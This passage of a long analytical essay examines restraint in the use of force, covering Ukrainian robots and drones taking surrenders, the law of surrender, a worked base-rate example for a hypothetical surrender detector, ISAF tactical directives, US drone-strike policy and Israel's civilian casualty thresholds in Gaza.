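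Some coverage exaggerated the robot's independence. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls it an autonomous combat machine, though the same article mentions remote supervision. DevDroid said the mission was "completed remotely", and dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* attributes the capture to the operator. The robot's software can detect and track targets, but nobody has reported that it recognized the surrender. DevDroid had not planned for one. Charter97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026) reports that the company's head of research was surprised to learn that soldiers had surrendered to one of its robots. The same model has also helped repel a Russian assault, according to the title of Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*, and whether it killed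 or captured depended on its operator.

That person had a practical reason to prefer capture. DevDroid noted in its announcement that "the exchange fund has been replenished", meaning Ukraine had three more prisoners to trade for its own. This motive would weaken if the exchanges stopped.

The largest claim so far dates from the autumn of 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine's Third Army Corps dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. Video of the prisoners shows human guards, and CNN could not verify the number of prisoners. It is also unclear how much the robots contributed to the surrender, since some prisoners said they had run out of supplies and had been eating bark and grass.

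### Surrender by appointment

Ukraine was already inviting Russians to surrender to drones in 2022, through a programme called "I Want to Live". *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes the procedure. A soldier contacts a hotline, receives coordinates and goes there to wait for a quadcopter. When it arrives, he raises his hands where its camera can see them. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian troops while he follows. If he loses sight of it, he waits for another. He has to be on time because the drone cannot stay in the air for long.

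The programme's spokesman said that by January 2023 the hotline was taking 200 to 300 calls a day and more than 4,000 people had asked to surrender. Jasutis and colleagues call the programme a great success, but these figures count requests rather than surrenders. At about the same time, the American military law teachers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte found public confirmation of only one surrender by this route, as they report in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023).

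Russia has used drones in the same way. In June 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) that a drone had guided a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions.

The case closest to the warning rule happened near Pokrovsk in July 2026. Over two days, a Ukrainian assault regiment used a drone with a loudspeaker to persuade three Russians to lay down their weapons and follow the drone, according to 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), which is based on the regiment's own video. On the usual reading of the law, the regiment could have attacked the men at any point before they surrendered.

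### What counts as a surrender

A soldier who wants to surrender must make that intention clear, but no treaty lists the signals. On land, the accepted signals are laying down weapons and raising both hands. Under the ICRC's commentary, raised hands alone are enough if the enemy has surprised a soldier who still has his weapon on him. A white flag is less certain because it is traditionally a request for talks. If the signal is ambiguous, the attacker does not have to presume a surrender.

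The Pentagon's Law of War Manual adds a second condition, that the other side must be able to accept the surrender, so taking custody has to be practical and safe. If the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one plane and raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks, this condition is not met, because the second pilot cannot land to collect them. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition, so a soldier who has clearly expressed his intention to surrender is protected whether or not accepting is feasible. They do require that the attacker could reasonably have noticed the signal and responded to it.

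According to US military logs leaked in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq radioed that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to aircraft, and the crew killed both men. The British scholar Adam Roberts called that advice "dogmatic and wrong". Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, had already signalled their surrender to an American drone in 1991, and coalition troops landed later and took them prisoner.

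Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte think that the answer depends on the circumstances, and that the Ukrainian programme qualifies. They compare the drone's operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners back. Like the infantryman, the operator can see the prisoners, acknowledge them and lead them. The drone need not be armed, since twenty Russians could surrender to an unarmed medic.

The comparison depends on having Ukrainian troops within walking distance. An operator can see a soldier raise his hands ten kilometres behind Russian lines just as well, but the soldier would have to walk out past his own army, perhaps under fire from it, and the drone's battery might not last. Nobody could search him, dress his wounds or feed him. On a strict reading of the American condition, the operator could conclude that accepting the surrender was not feasible and fire. But the same manual forbids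 refusing a surrender merely because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient, and it is hard to say when a surrender is not feasible to accept rather than just inconvenient.

The reading of Jasutis and colleagues is closer to the treaty text and avoids making it impossible to surrender to a long-range drone. They cite a manual on air and missile warfare that describes the duty as one to stop attacking, not necessarily to detain. The drawback is that a soldier could raise his hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up his rifle when it left. Picking up the rifle would make him a lawful target again, but the drone would no longer be there to attack him.

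### Whether an expendable machine can afford to wait

Corn and colleagues objected to the least harmful means rule partly because a soldier who pauses to consider capture may die. When a robot makes the capture, a pause may only get the robot wrecked. Hambling writes that meeting an enemy face to face always carries the risk of a trap, and that remote capture spares the captor a split-second decision about life and death. The robot in the January footage costs $26,000 to $29,000, and an army might risk that much money so that an enemy can live, even if it will not ask a soldier to take an extra chance.

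The argument works well for an isolated dugout that the attackers can approach in their own time, but less well when other people depend on the robot. The same brigade said that a single armed robot had held a frontline position for 45 days with no soldiers there. If a robot like that stops to warn an advancing assault group, the delay doesn't endanger its operator, but the group can destroy the robot or go round it and reach the troops behind.

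Replacing a robot in the middle of a battle is also harder than buying one. Hambling reports that small explosive drones destroy most of the ground robots that are lost, and a robot that stands still to play a recorded message gives the drones time to find it.

Robots can also lose contact with their operators. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that operators control most ground robots by radio, which the enemy can jam, or through a fibre-optic cable, which limits their range and which a blast can cut. If a person has to judge each surrender, the designers must decide what the robot does when it loses contact. If it holds its fire, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer, but if it fires on its own, no person is judging whether its targets are surrendering.

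In Iraq in 2003, fighters pretended to surrender and killed American marines who came forward. US soldiers then became much quicker to shoot anyone who surrendered in the wrong way. Islamic State fighters tried something similar in Mosul in 2017. A false surrender to a robot need not kill anyone, so an army could give more people the benefit of the doubt. This seems to be the best part of the argument, though an enemy who finds that the trick works will repeat it.

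Custody remains the hardest part, because a tracked robot with a machine gun cannot search a man or tie his hands. Ukrainian special forces have used a ground robot to carry a prisoner to the rear, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026), but other members of the force were there to receive him. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground. If troops have to cross open ground to fetch a prisoner, a capture-first rule exposes them to the danger the robot was meant to spare them. A warning rule does not require them to cross, because a soldier who accepts the offer to surrender can often walk to his captors. The fact that robots are expendable is therefore a good reason to require a warning and a short wait where no friendly troops depend on the robot, but a much weaker reason to require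 capture in general.

### A surrender detector in numbers

In all of these cases a person interpreted the signal. Jasutis and colleagues point out that if AI were to interpret it instead, someone would first have to establish whether the AI could recognize a surrender. Real surrenders are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector would be wrong most of the times it held fire.

In a hypothetical example, a robot meets enemy soldiers 1,000 times, and in 20 of these encounters they are really surrendering. Its detector recognizes 95% of the real surrenders and wrongly detects a surrender in 5% of the other 980.

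| | Robot holds fire | Robot may fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real surrender | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No surrender | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The robot holds its fire 68 times, but only 19 of those holds, or 28%, are for real surrenders. If *p* is the share of encounters that are real surrenders, the share of holds that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). Against a starving garrison in which one encounter in five is a surrender, 83% of holds would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of surrendering and fighting soldiers, the figure would be 95%, which would badly mislead a commander on an ordinary front.

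In the table's 19 real surrenders, holding fire is the legal minimum. The one missed surrender may be a violation if the attacker should have recognized it. In the 49 false alarms, the robot spares lawful targets, which is more restraint than the law requires.

Commanders will also complain about the false alarms. Suppose a commander has the detector adjusted so that it raises false alarms in only 1% of cases but catches 70% of real surrenders. It now misses six surrenders instead of one, though it seems greatly improved because it holds fire about 24 times and is right in 14 of them.

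The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens while the robot pauses. If one in ten leads to the loss of a $28,000 robot, the army loses about five robots, or $140,000, while sparing 19 people who had surrendered. If one of the 49 false alarms lets an assault group reach a friendly platoon, soldiers could die. With a working link, the robot could pass its 68 alarms to an operator, who could dismiss most of the false ones within seconds. The operator would not see the missed surrender, because it raised no alarm. The 5% false-alarm rate would also rise once the enemy learned which gesture stops the robot.

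### Weapons that use every permission

Even a perfect surrender detector would only keep a weapon within the law. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky, law professors in Jerusalem and Haifa, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow IHL better than soldiers do, but still object to them. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so soldiers can always decline to fire, and some do. An army whose weapons attacked every lawful target they found would always use all the force the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky think this would betray the humanitarian ethos of IHL without breaking any particular rule.

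Their main example comes from George Orwell, who, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories of soldiers who spared enemies the law did not protect.

These stories can be read as examples of compassion, which machines lack, but soldiers also kill out of anger and fear. Kevin Jon Heller has argued that any comparison with machines must count those killings too. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by basing their case on a person's ability to decide otherwise, whether for a good reason or on a whim. They regard this ability as part of human dignity, both for the soldier who decides and for the target, who can still hope to be spared.

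They therefore want a person to be able to intervene during the attack, as the crew at Kharkiv could. They worry less about decision-support systems, because an officer may defer to software about whether a target is lawful and still decide to spare it for reasons unrelated to the law. This standard is easy to meet, because an officer's formal power to refuse counts even when pressure and haste mean that he hardly ever uses it.

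The paper concedes two points. First, if autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the loss of choice, though the paper would expect a state to make a strong case for this, ideally in its weapons review. Second, the paper's argument would be weaker if someone built weapons that hold back where the law would let them fire. It finds few signs that states plan to do this, however, and doubts that they have much incentive. It adds that a weapon programmed to show mercy would still be following a script.

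The people who write the robot's script can still choose restraint. A commander who sends out a robot with a sixty-second warning has chosen to use less force than the law permits against every soldier it meets. A rule against firing on people who are visibly unarmed and not fighting would probably have spared Orwell's man and most of the others in Walzer's stories, without a programmer having to foresee a soldier holding up his trousers. It would not help in a case that fitted no rule. A soldier who knows that a robot always stops for raised hands has better grounds for hope than one who depends on a stranger's mood. But he can rely on the robot only while its owners leave the rule switched on, and Orwell's commander had no comparable way to switch off Orwell's restraint.

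## Rules of engagement in Afghanistan and US drone strikes

Armies already impose and lift restraints on human soldiers by issuing and rewriting rules of engagement. NATO's commanders in Afghanistan and three American presidents did this partly in public. Their orders show what happens to a limit on force once troops have to apply it and successors inherit it.

### How rules of engagement work

States keep most of their rules of engagement secret, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from teaching material. One widely used example is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote for an institute in Sanremo, Italy, that teaches the law of war. According to the handbook, national authorities or sometimes the governing body of an organization such as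 the UN issue the rules. Staff officers draft them alongside the plan for the operation, with help from a legal adviser. The rules are binding orders in some countries and only guidance in others.

Rules of engagement combine law, policy and tactics. A government may forbid something the law allows, perhaps to reassure an ally, but its policy cannot authorize what the law forbids. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them.

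The handbook is mostly a menu of numbered rules with blanks to fill in. Rule 23A forbids warning shots, 23D permits them, and 23B permits them only near whatever the drafter writes in the blank. If the issued rules do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they may take it only in self-defence.

Some of the options are stricter than the law. A commander may, for example, "prohibit attacks in which any collateral damage is a foreseeable consequence". This order would rule out attacks that proportionality allows, such as one that wrecks a neighbour's house, or even kills the neighbour, to destroy an important enough target. He may also tell his troops to disable a target instead of destroying it, or cap the number of civilians an attack may be expected to kill. Boddens Hosang, a Dutch defence ministry lawyer, adds in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that a directive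 may forbid artillery to fire unless someone can see the target, even where firing without an observer would be lawful.

A commander who finds the rules too tight asks his superiors for a change, explaining why he needs it and what will happen without it. In the handbook's worked example, a naval force is enforcing UN sanctions on a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo harass the force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its waters. The force's commander asks for permission to use force against the interference and to enter Bravo's territorial sea. His superior grants the first request but refuses the second, because the UN Secretary-General is about to try diplomacy. Nobody on the ships could have known about the diplomacy from what they could see. The reply also restates every rule in force, so the commander needs to keep only the latest message.

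The sample reply mistakenly authorizes Rule 20C in its opening paragraph, while the list below adds 20D. A naval officer would soon see that the sender meant 20D, because 20C was already in force. A program that acted on the opening paragraph would switch on 20C again and miss 20D.

### Self-defence and hostile intent

ROE usually do not restrict self-defence. Boddens Hosang explains that most legal systems treat it as an inherent right, or at least as a personal decision, so the rules generally include a sentence confirming that they do not limit it. Because the right also depends on each country's own law, it is hard for a coalition to write one version for all its members. However, Cole and colleagues note that some states let commanders restrict even a soldier's right to defend himself.

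Under the handbook, the right of self-defense arises when someone attacks or shows hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent attack. Troops have to judge both capability and intention. Possible signs of hostile intent include aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range, passing on targeting information and ignoring a warning, but Cole and colleagues stress that no checklist can establish it conclusively. If there is time, troops should shout, signal or change course to see how the other side reacts.

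The extra limits on collateral damage do not generally apply in self-defence, so the more loosely an army interprets "imminent", the more of its shooting counts as self-defence and escapes those limits. American standing rules have long stated that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, cites "When Did Imminent Stop Meaning Immediate?", an article by Eric Montalvo, a military officer.

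### The 2009 tactical directive

By 2009 the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, had killed many civilians in air strikes. One bombing in Shindand, in the west, killed 92, according to *Air power in Afghanistan* (2014), by AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence. In May 2009 American aircraft bombed the village of Garani in Farah province during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that US Central Command found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first unless there was a direct or imminent threat.

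General Stanley McChrystal, who took command that June, turned this advice into an order on 2 July. He told commanders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*). If Taliban fighters took cover in a family compound, troops could break contact and wait them out. Afghan rather than foreign forces were to search houses, and foreign troops were not to enter or fire on mosques except in self-defence. McChrystal allowed air strikes on homes only under "very limited and prescribed conditions" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*).

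A house from which fighters are shooting is normally a military objective, and the law allows an attack on it if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. McChrystal asked his troops to forgo such attacks for strategic reasons. He argued that foreign forces could win every firefight and still lose the war if they turned the population against them. AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009) quotes British officers as saying that the change brought ISAF into line with long-standing Royal Air Force procedures.

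The exception for troops in danger was soon misapplied. In September 2009 an air strike near Kunduz hit two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked, killing 142 people by AOAV's count. The German colonel who called in the American jets had falsely told the pilots that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which brought the strike under looser rules.

General David Petraeus replaced the directive in August 2010. Under the version that ISAF published as *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010), whoever approved a strike first had to determine that no civilians were present. If that person could not assess the risk, the strike was prohibited, except under two secret conditions concerning danger to ISAF and Afghan troops. Petraeus also forbade his subordinates to tighten the directive without his approval, apparently in response to excessive caution. The Irish Times' *Petraeus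 clarifies rules on air strikes* reports concern that some troops had avoided calling for aircraft even when it would have been appropriate. If each level of command adds its own margin of safety, the soldier at the bottom may work under a much stricter rule than the general wrote.

Even plain words in the rules needed interpretation. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that troops should try to spare a building with four walls and a roof but could attack one with three walls and no roof. *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*, a release from the US military's media service, DVIDS, gives the official list of changes. The list is less specific and refers to guidelines for places where civilians are known or likely to be present.

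Petraeus's successor, General John Allen, told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, every compound a civilian building and every inhabited place occupied by civilians "until otherwise apparent" (ISAF, 2011). According to AOAV, NATO later ordered pilots not to bomb civilian dwellings at all, after a strike killed 18 civilians in Logar province. The restraint therefore lasted through two changes of commander and became stricter in places. The original reason for it still applied, because each general needed Afghan support.

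### Civilian deaths before and after

The UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, counted civilian deaths each year and attributed most of them to one side or the other. Its category "pro-government forces" covers both foreign and Afghan troops.

| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |
| Caused by pro-government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, in air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |

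Deaths from air attacks fell by 52% between 2009 and 2010, even though pro-government forces used aircraft significantly more, as UNAMA noted. This is the best evidence that the directive worked. But deaths had already fallen by about a third between 2008 and 2009, and the directive covered only half of 2009. Some of the decline may be due to earlier orders and to the arrival of more ground troops who could see what they were shooting at. UNAMA also did not claim that its count was complete.

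The total kept rising because insurgents were killing more people. In 2009, the number they killed rose by 41%, according to Defence IQ's *UNAMA calls for safety first, as civilian casualties rise by 14%* (2010). An order to one side could do little about that directly, but McChrystal believed it would help indirectly by giving Afghans fewer reasons to join or assist the insurgents.

Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested part of this theory in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They used military records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties between January 2009 and March 2010, sorted by district and week. They compared later violence in districts that had followed similar trends before foreign forces harmed civilians in one but not the other. A typical incident of civilian harm, with about two casualties, led to roughly six additional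 violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The effect was local, which suggested to them that people were reacting to losses in their own area rather than to propaganda about distant ones.

The study supports the reasoning behind the directive but does not test the directive itself. Matching on past violence cannot rule out that a new offensive caused both the civilian casualties and the later attacks. The records omit casualties that the military never learned about. The same team found no comparable reaction in Iraq, so a commander elsewhere could not assume that sparing civilians would mean fewer attacks.

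### Whether the rules cost soldiers' lives

Many soldiers thought the policy put them in greater danger. Troops complained that they could not call in aircraft against buildings where they suspected the Taliban were hiding, or fire on militant positions before taking fire themselves, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Coalition deaths rose from about 300 in 2008 to more than 500 in 2009 and more than 700 in 2010.

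Those totals are weak evidence against the rules. The United States roughly tripled its force in Afghanistan over the period and sent many of the new troops into Taliban strongholds in the south. Roadside bombs killed more troops than anything else, and permission to bomb houses would have prevented few of those deaths. Larry Lewis, who helped lead a US military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2010, concluded that efforts to reduce them had not increased casualties among friendly forces.

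The complaint is more convincing in particular fights. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops outside the village of Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border. The advisers repeatedly asked for artillery but did not get enough in time, and five Americans and several Afghans died. Survivors blamed the new rules, but military investigators blamed poor leadership at the command post, whose officers had failed to send help that the directive allowed.

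Both accounts may be right. A staff officer who expects to be punished for killing civilians, but not for answering slowly, will probably read an ambiguous order strictly. Petraeus's ban on further restrictions addressed this problem. But it could not prevent another, that restraint may spare one patrol an attack next month while exposing a different patrol to danger this afternoon. Averages across districts do not show the danger to the second patrol, which has good reason to object.

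As with the robots in Ukraine, most of the complaint no longer applies when no friendly troops depend on an unmanned weapon. Its owner could then withhold the self-defence exception altogether, which would close the loophole used at Kunduz.

### "Near certainty" and its revisions

Meanwhile, the United States was killing suspected terrorists in countries where it had few or no troops. In May 2013 President Obama issued his Presidential Policy Guidance for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", so it did not cover the war in Afghanistan. Before a lethal strike, officials needed near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

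Each of these conditions went beyond the law of war as the government read it. The proportionality rule permits some expected civilian deaths, and status-based targeting does not require that the target personally pose a threat. The preference for capture resembles the duty that Goodman defended the same year, but the government adopted it as policy and explained it partly by saying that prisoners can provide intelligence. American forces captured a few men, including an al-Qaeda suspect in Tripoli that October, but strikes remained far more common. The president could approve exceptions to the conditions.

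The guidance did not attach a number to "near certainty". American intelligence agencies have a scale for their own reports, on which "nearly certain" means a probability of 95 to 99%. If each strike has a probability *p* of harming no civilians, and strikes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* strikes harms civilians is 1 − *p*ⁿ. If officials applied the agencies' range to strikes, the chance of harming civilians at least once in a hundred strikes would be 63% when *p* is 99%, and more than 99% when *p* is 95%.

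In January 2015 a drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. Their captors had kept them out of sight, so longer surveillance made officials more confident in a mistaken judgment.

President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. His rules dropped the requirement of a continuing, imminent threat and let commanders approve strikes under a plan for each country, without sending individual cases to the White House. They kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the general standard but allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported that when President Biden's officials reviewed the country plans in 2021, they found that some required near certainty only for women and children, and accepted "reasonable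 certainty" for adult men.

Biden suspended the 2017 rules on taking office and replaced them in October 2022. The new rules restored the preference for capture and the requirement of near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. They also required Biden's own approval before the military or the CIA could add a person to the list of targets. They still did not cover strikes to defend American or partner troops. This exception applied to much of the campaign in Somalia, where the Americans often described their strikes as collective self-defence of Somali forces.

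Early in 2025 the second Trump administration lifted these limits and gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to strike. American strikes in Somalia rose from about ten in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025. From September 2025 the US military also attacked boats that it suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, killing more than a hundred people by the end of the year. For decades the Coast Guard had stopped such boats and arrested their crews, and capture was clearly feasible in many of the 2025 cases. Many lawyers deny that the law of war applies to the crews, so the dispute is about the legal minimum as well as policy.

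The drone rules changed direction three times in eight years, each time after a new president took office. McChrystal's successors shared his aim and could see the local harm that abandoning it would cause. A new president who thinks his predecessor was too cautious has no such reason to keep the rules, and people living under drones in Somalia cannot vote in US elections.

### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

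On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it carried a bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. The commander of US forces in the region said the strike had met a standard of "reasonable certainty". An Air Force investigator found no breach of the law, but he found that the crew had interpreted ordinary behaviour to fit what they expected. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile hit.

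Partly in response, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin published an action plan in August 2022 to reduce civilian harm. It placed specialists with the commands that plan strikes, set common procedures for investigating reports of civilian deaths, and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes and train staff. It also aimed to counter the kind of confirmation bias that had misled the crew in Kabul. In December 2023 the department turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

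The programme lost its political support when the administration changed. In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close both the centre and the office that ran the policy, and most of the specialists left or moved to other work. Hegseth also dismissed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and that September he told generals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". Congress had written the centre into law in December 2022, so the department could not formally abolish it without new legislation, but the centre had hardly any staff left and could do little.

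The cuts affect more than the strikes the specialists might have questioned. A standard such as near certainty depends on a reliable record of how often officials were wrong. Allen's 2011 directive required troops to inspect the ground after strikes where they could do so safely, and to investigate every allegation of civilian casualties. Without that work, an army can keep the same standard in its rules without anyone knowing whether its strikes meet it.

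### What a machine would need to follow such rules

Some terms in these orders are easy to define for a machine. McChrystal's separate directive on night raids, in the version DVIDS carried, covers offensive operations that involve entering a building between nautical twilight and nautical dawn. A machine could almost apply it with a clock, a map and an almanac. "Residential compound" is harder to define, as the test of walls and roofs showed, and "hostile intent" is harder still.

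Programmers could turn the signs of hostile intent into measurements, such as whether a rifle points within a few degrees of friendly troops or whether a vehicle keeps approaching after two warnings. This would produce the checklist that Cole and colleagues thought could not exist. It would misjudge some people, such as a deaf driver who misses both warnings. An enemy who learned the list could also keep his behavior just short of what it counts as hostile. A commander might accept these errors if the robot could only block the road or call an operator, but should be much less willing to accept them if it could kill.

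As with the surrender detector, a sensor's chance of error depends on how common the thing it looks for is, so near certainty is harder to apply than it looks, even though it sounds like a probability. Suppose a sensor detects civilians in 95% of the houses that contain them and never raises a false alarm. In a village where four houses in five hold civilians, its reports that nobody is there will be wrong one time in six, because 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) is about 0.17. Where only three houses in ten hold civilians, those reports will be wrong about one time in fifty. The same sensor would therefore meet a 95% standard in the second village but fall well short of it in the first. Allen's presumption that inhabited places contain civilians amounts to starting with a high estimate of the chance that civilians are present and lowering it only on strong evidence.

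To show with 95% confidence that a machine wrongly clears fewer than one house in a hundred, testers need 299 representative cases without an error. The cases must include people who are hidden, as the two hostages were, or the result will overstate the machine's accuracy.

Petraeus's rule on uncertainty is simpler to build. The software must distinguish between finding no civilians and being unable to tell whether any are present, and it must hold fire when it can't tell. His two exceptions are harder to build because they depend on danger to friendly troops. After Kunduz, a designer would want evidence of that danger beyond an operator's unsupported report.

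The machine also needs a way to receive new rules while it is in the air. Boddens Hosang expects that autonomous weapons may eventually need ROE written for the particular weapon rather than for its operator. The handbook's message system is a reasonable model. Each message would contain the complete set of rules and replace the last one, and anything it did not permit would be forbidden. The sender would have to prove their identity, since an enemy could send a false ceasefire order. Any commander in the chain could tighten the rules immediately, but only the authority that issued a limit could loosen it. If the link failed, the machine could keep following its current rules until a set time and then stop attacking.

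An army might reject parts of this design. Petraeus did not want every subordinate to be free to add restrictions, and if a weapon stops attacking when its link fails, an enemy could eventually stop it by jamming the link. A working update channel would also make restraint easier to remove, because a new defence secretary could loosen the rules for a whole fleet of drones with one message. McChrystal thought his directive required "a cultural shift" among his troops, and habits learned that way can outlast the order that created them, but drones would have no such habits.

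## Civilian casualty thresholds in Israel's strikes on Gaza

Obama's guidance required near certainty that no civilian would die, but commanders in other campaigns have used numerical limits. A civilian casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval or is forbidden. Israel's military raised its threshold for strikes on Gaza within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and journalists have since reconstructed much of what it ordered.

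The Israeli programs involved, Lavender and the Gospel, are decision-support systems. They helped produce targets, but officers approved the strikes and aircrews dropped the bombs. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because a numerical limit, such as a casualty threshold, is one of the easiest to write into software.

### How a threshold works

Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to Human Rights Watch, American planners used a computer model to find the bomb, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that would achieve the strike's aim with the fewest civilian casualties. An officer may decide on the strike himself if the estimate is within the limit for his level of command, and otherwise has to ask his superiors. The US military called this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or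 NCV.

A casualty threshold is a policy setting that determines only who has to judge whether a strike is legal. It cannot replace the legal test of proportionality, which depends on the particular target. If the limit is ten civilian deaths, a strike that would kill eight civilians to destroy one truck is within the limit but probably unlawful. Destroying the headquarters running an offensive may be lawful even if the strike would kill fifteen.

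JINSA, an American institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, defends casualty thresholds by arguing that they restrict what each level of command may decide and do not authorize anyone to kill that many civilians. Thresholds should work that way, but this depends on officers weighing each strike that falls under the limit. An officer in a hurry may treat the number as permission.

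Governments also set civilian casualty thresholds for reasons unrelated to any particular target. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the American threshold varied by region for political reasons. It was zero in Afghanistan, where civilian deaths damaged relations with the government, but the Pentagon decided differently in Iraq and Syria because it saw Islamic State as a greater threat.

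### American numbers in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any target with an estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. Marc Garlasco, a Pentagon intelligence analyst at the time, recalls in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* that a strike on Saddam Hussein could kill up to 29 people without difficulty, but at thirty the planners had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush. The article also cites a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who found that officials almost always approved such strikes on important targets. If so, the threshold mostly delayed these strikes rather than preventing them.

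The system worked fairly well for targets that planners had studied for months. A senior officer told Human Rights Watch that his command had briefed Bush on about two dozen targets with high estimates of civilian harm, and had struck twenty. The system worked badly for the fifty hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. Planners often located the leaders by satellite phone, which gave a position accurate only to within a hundred metres. They also did not always estimate civilian harm adequately. None of the fifty strikes killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of them and counted 42 civilian deaths.

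The United States at times set a stricter limit in the later war against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, recalled that the limit was typically zero civilian casualties for a strike on a low-level commander, compared with thirty for one on Osama bin Laden. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to cause fifteen. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* recounts that after an air strike killed civilians at Hatra in Iraq, a military report could state plainly that the strike had broken the rule, because the rule read "NCV = 0". The Pentagon removed these values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

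### Israel's orders after 7 October

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, gives the most detailed account of the Israeli orders. Israeli procedures had four levels of risk, under which a strike could endanger no civilians, up to five, up to ten or up to twenty. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians and rarely to ten or more, although the actual toll was sometimes much higher.

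At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's high command made the highest civilian casualty threshold the standard one. Mid-ranking officers could now risk twenty civilian lives in each strike, and the list of permitted targets grew to include the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts, and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. The limits then changed several times.

| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
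| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may endanger up to 20 civilians per strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The daily limit ends |
| 5 November | Strikes on low-ranking fighters who pose no imminent threat need special permission above 10 civilians |
| Late January 2024 | Nearly all strikes above 10 need special permission, except those on the most senior commanders |

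Even after January, mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer, which was still far looser than the pre-war practice.

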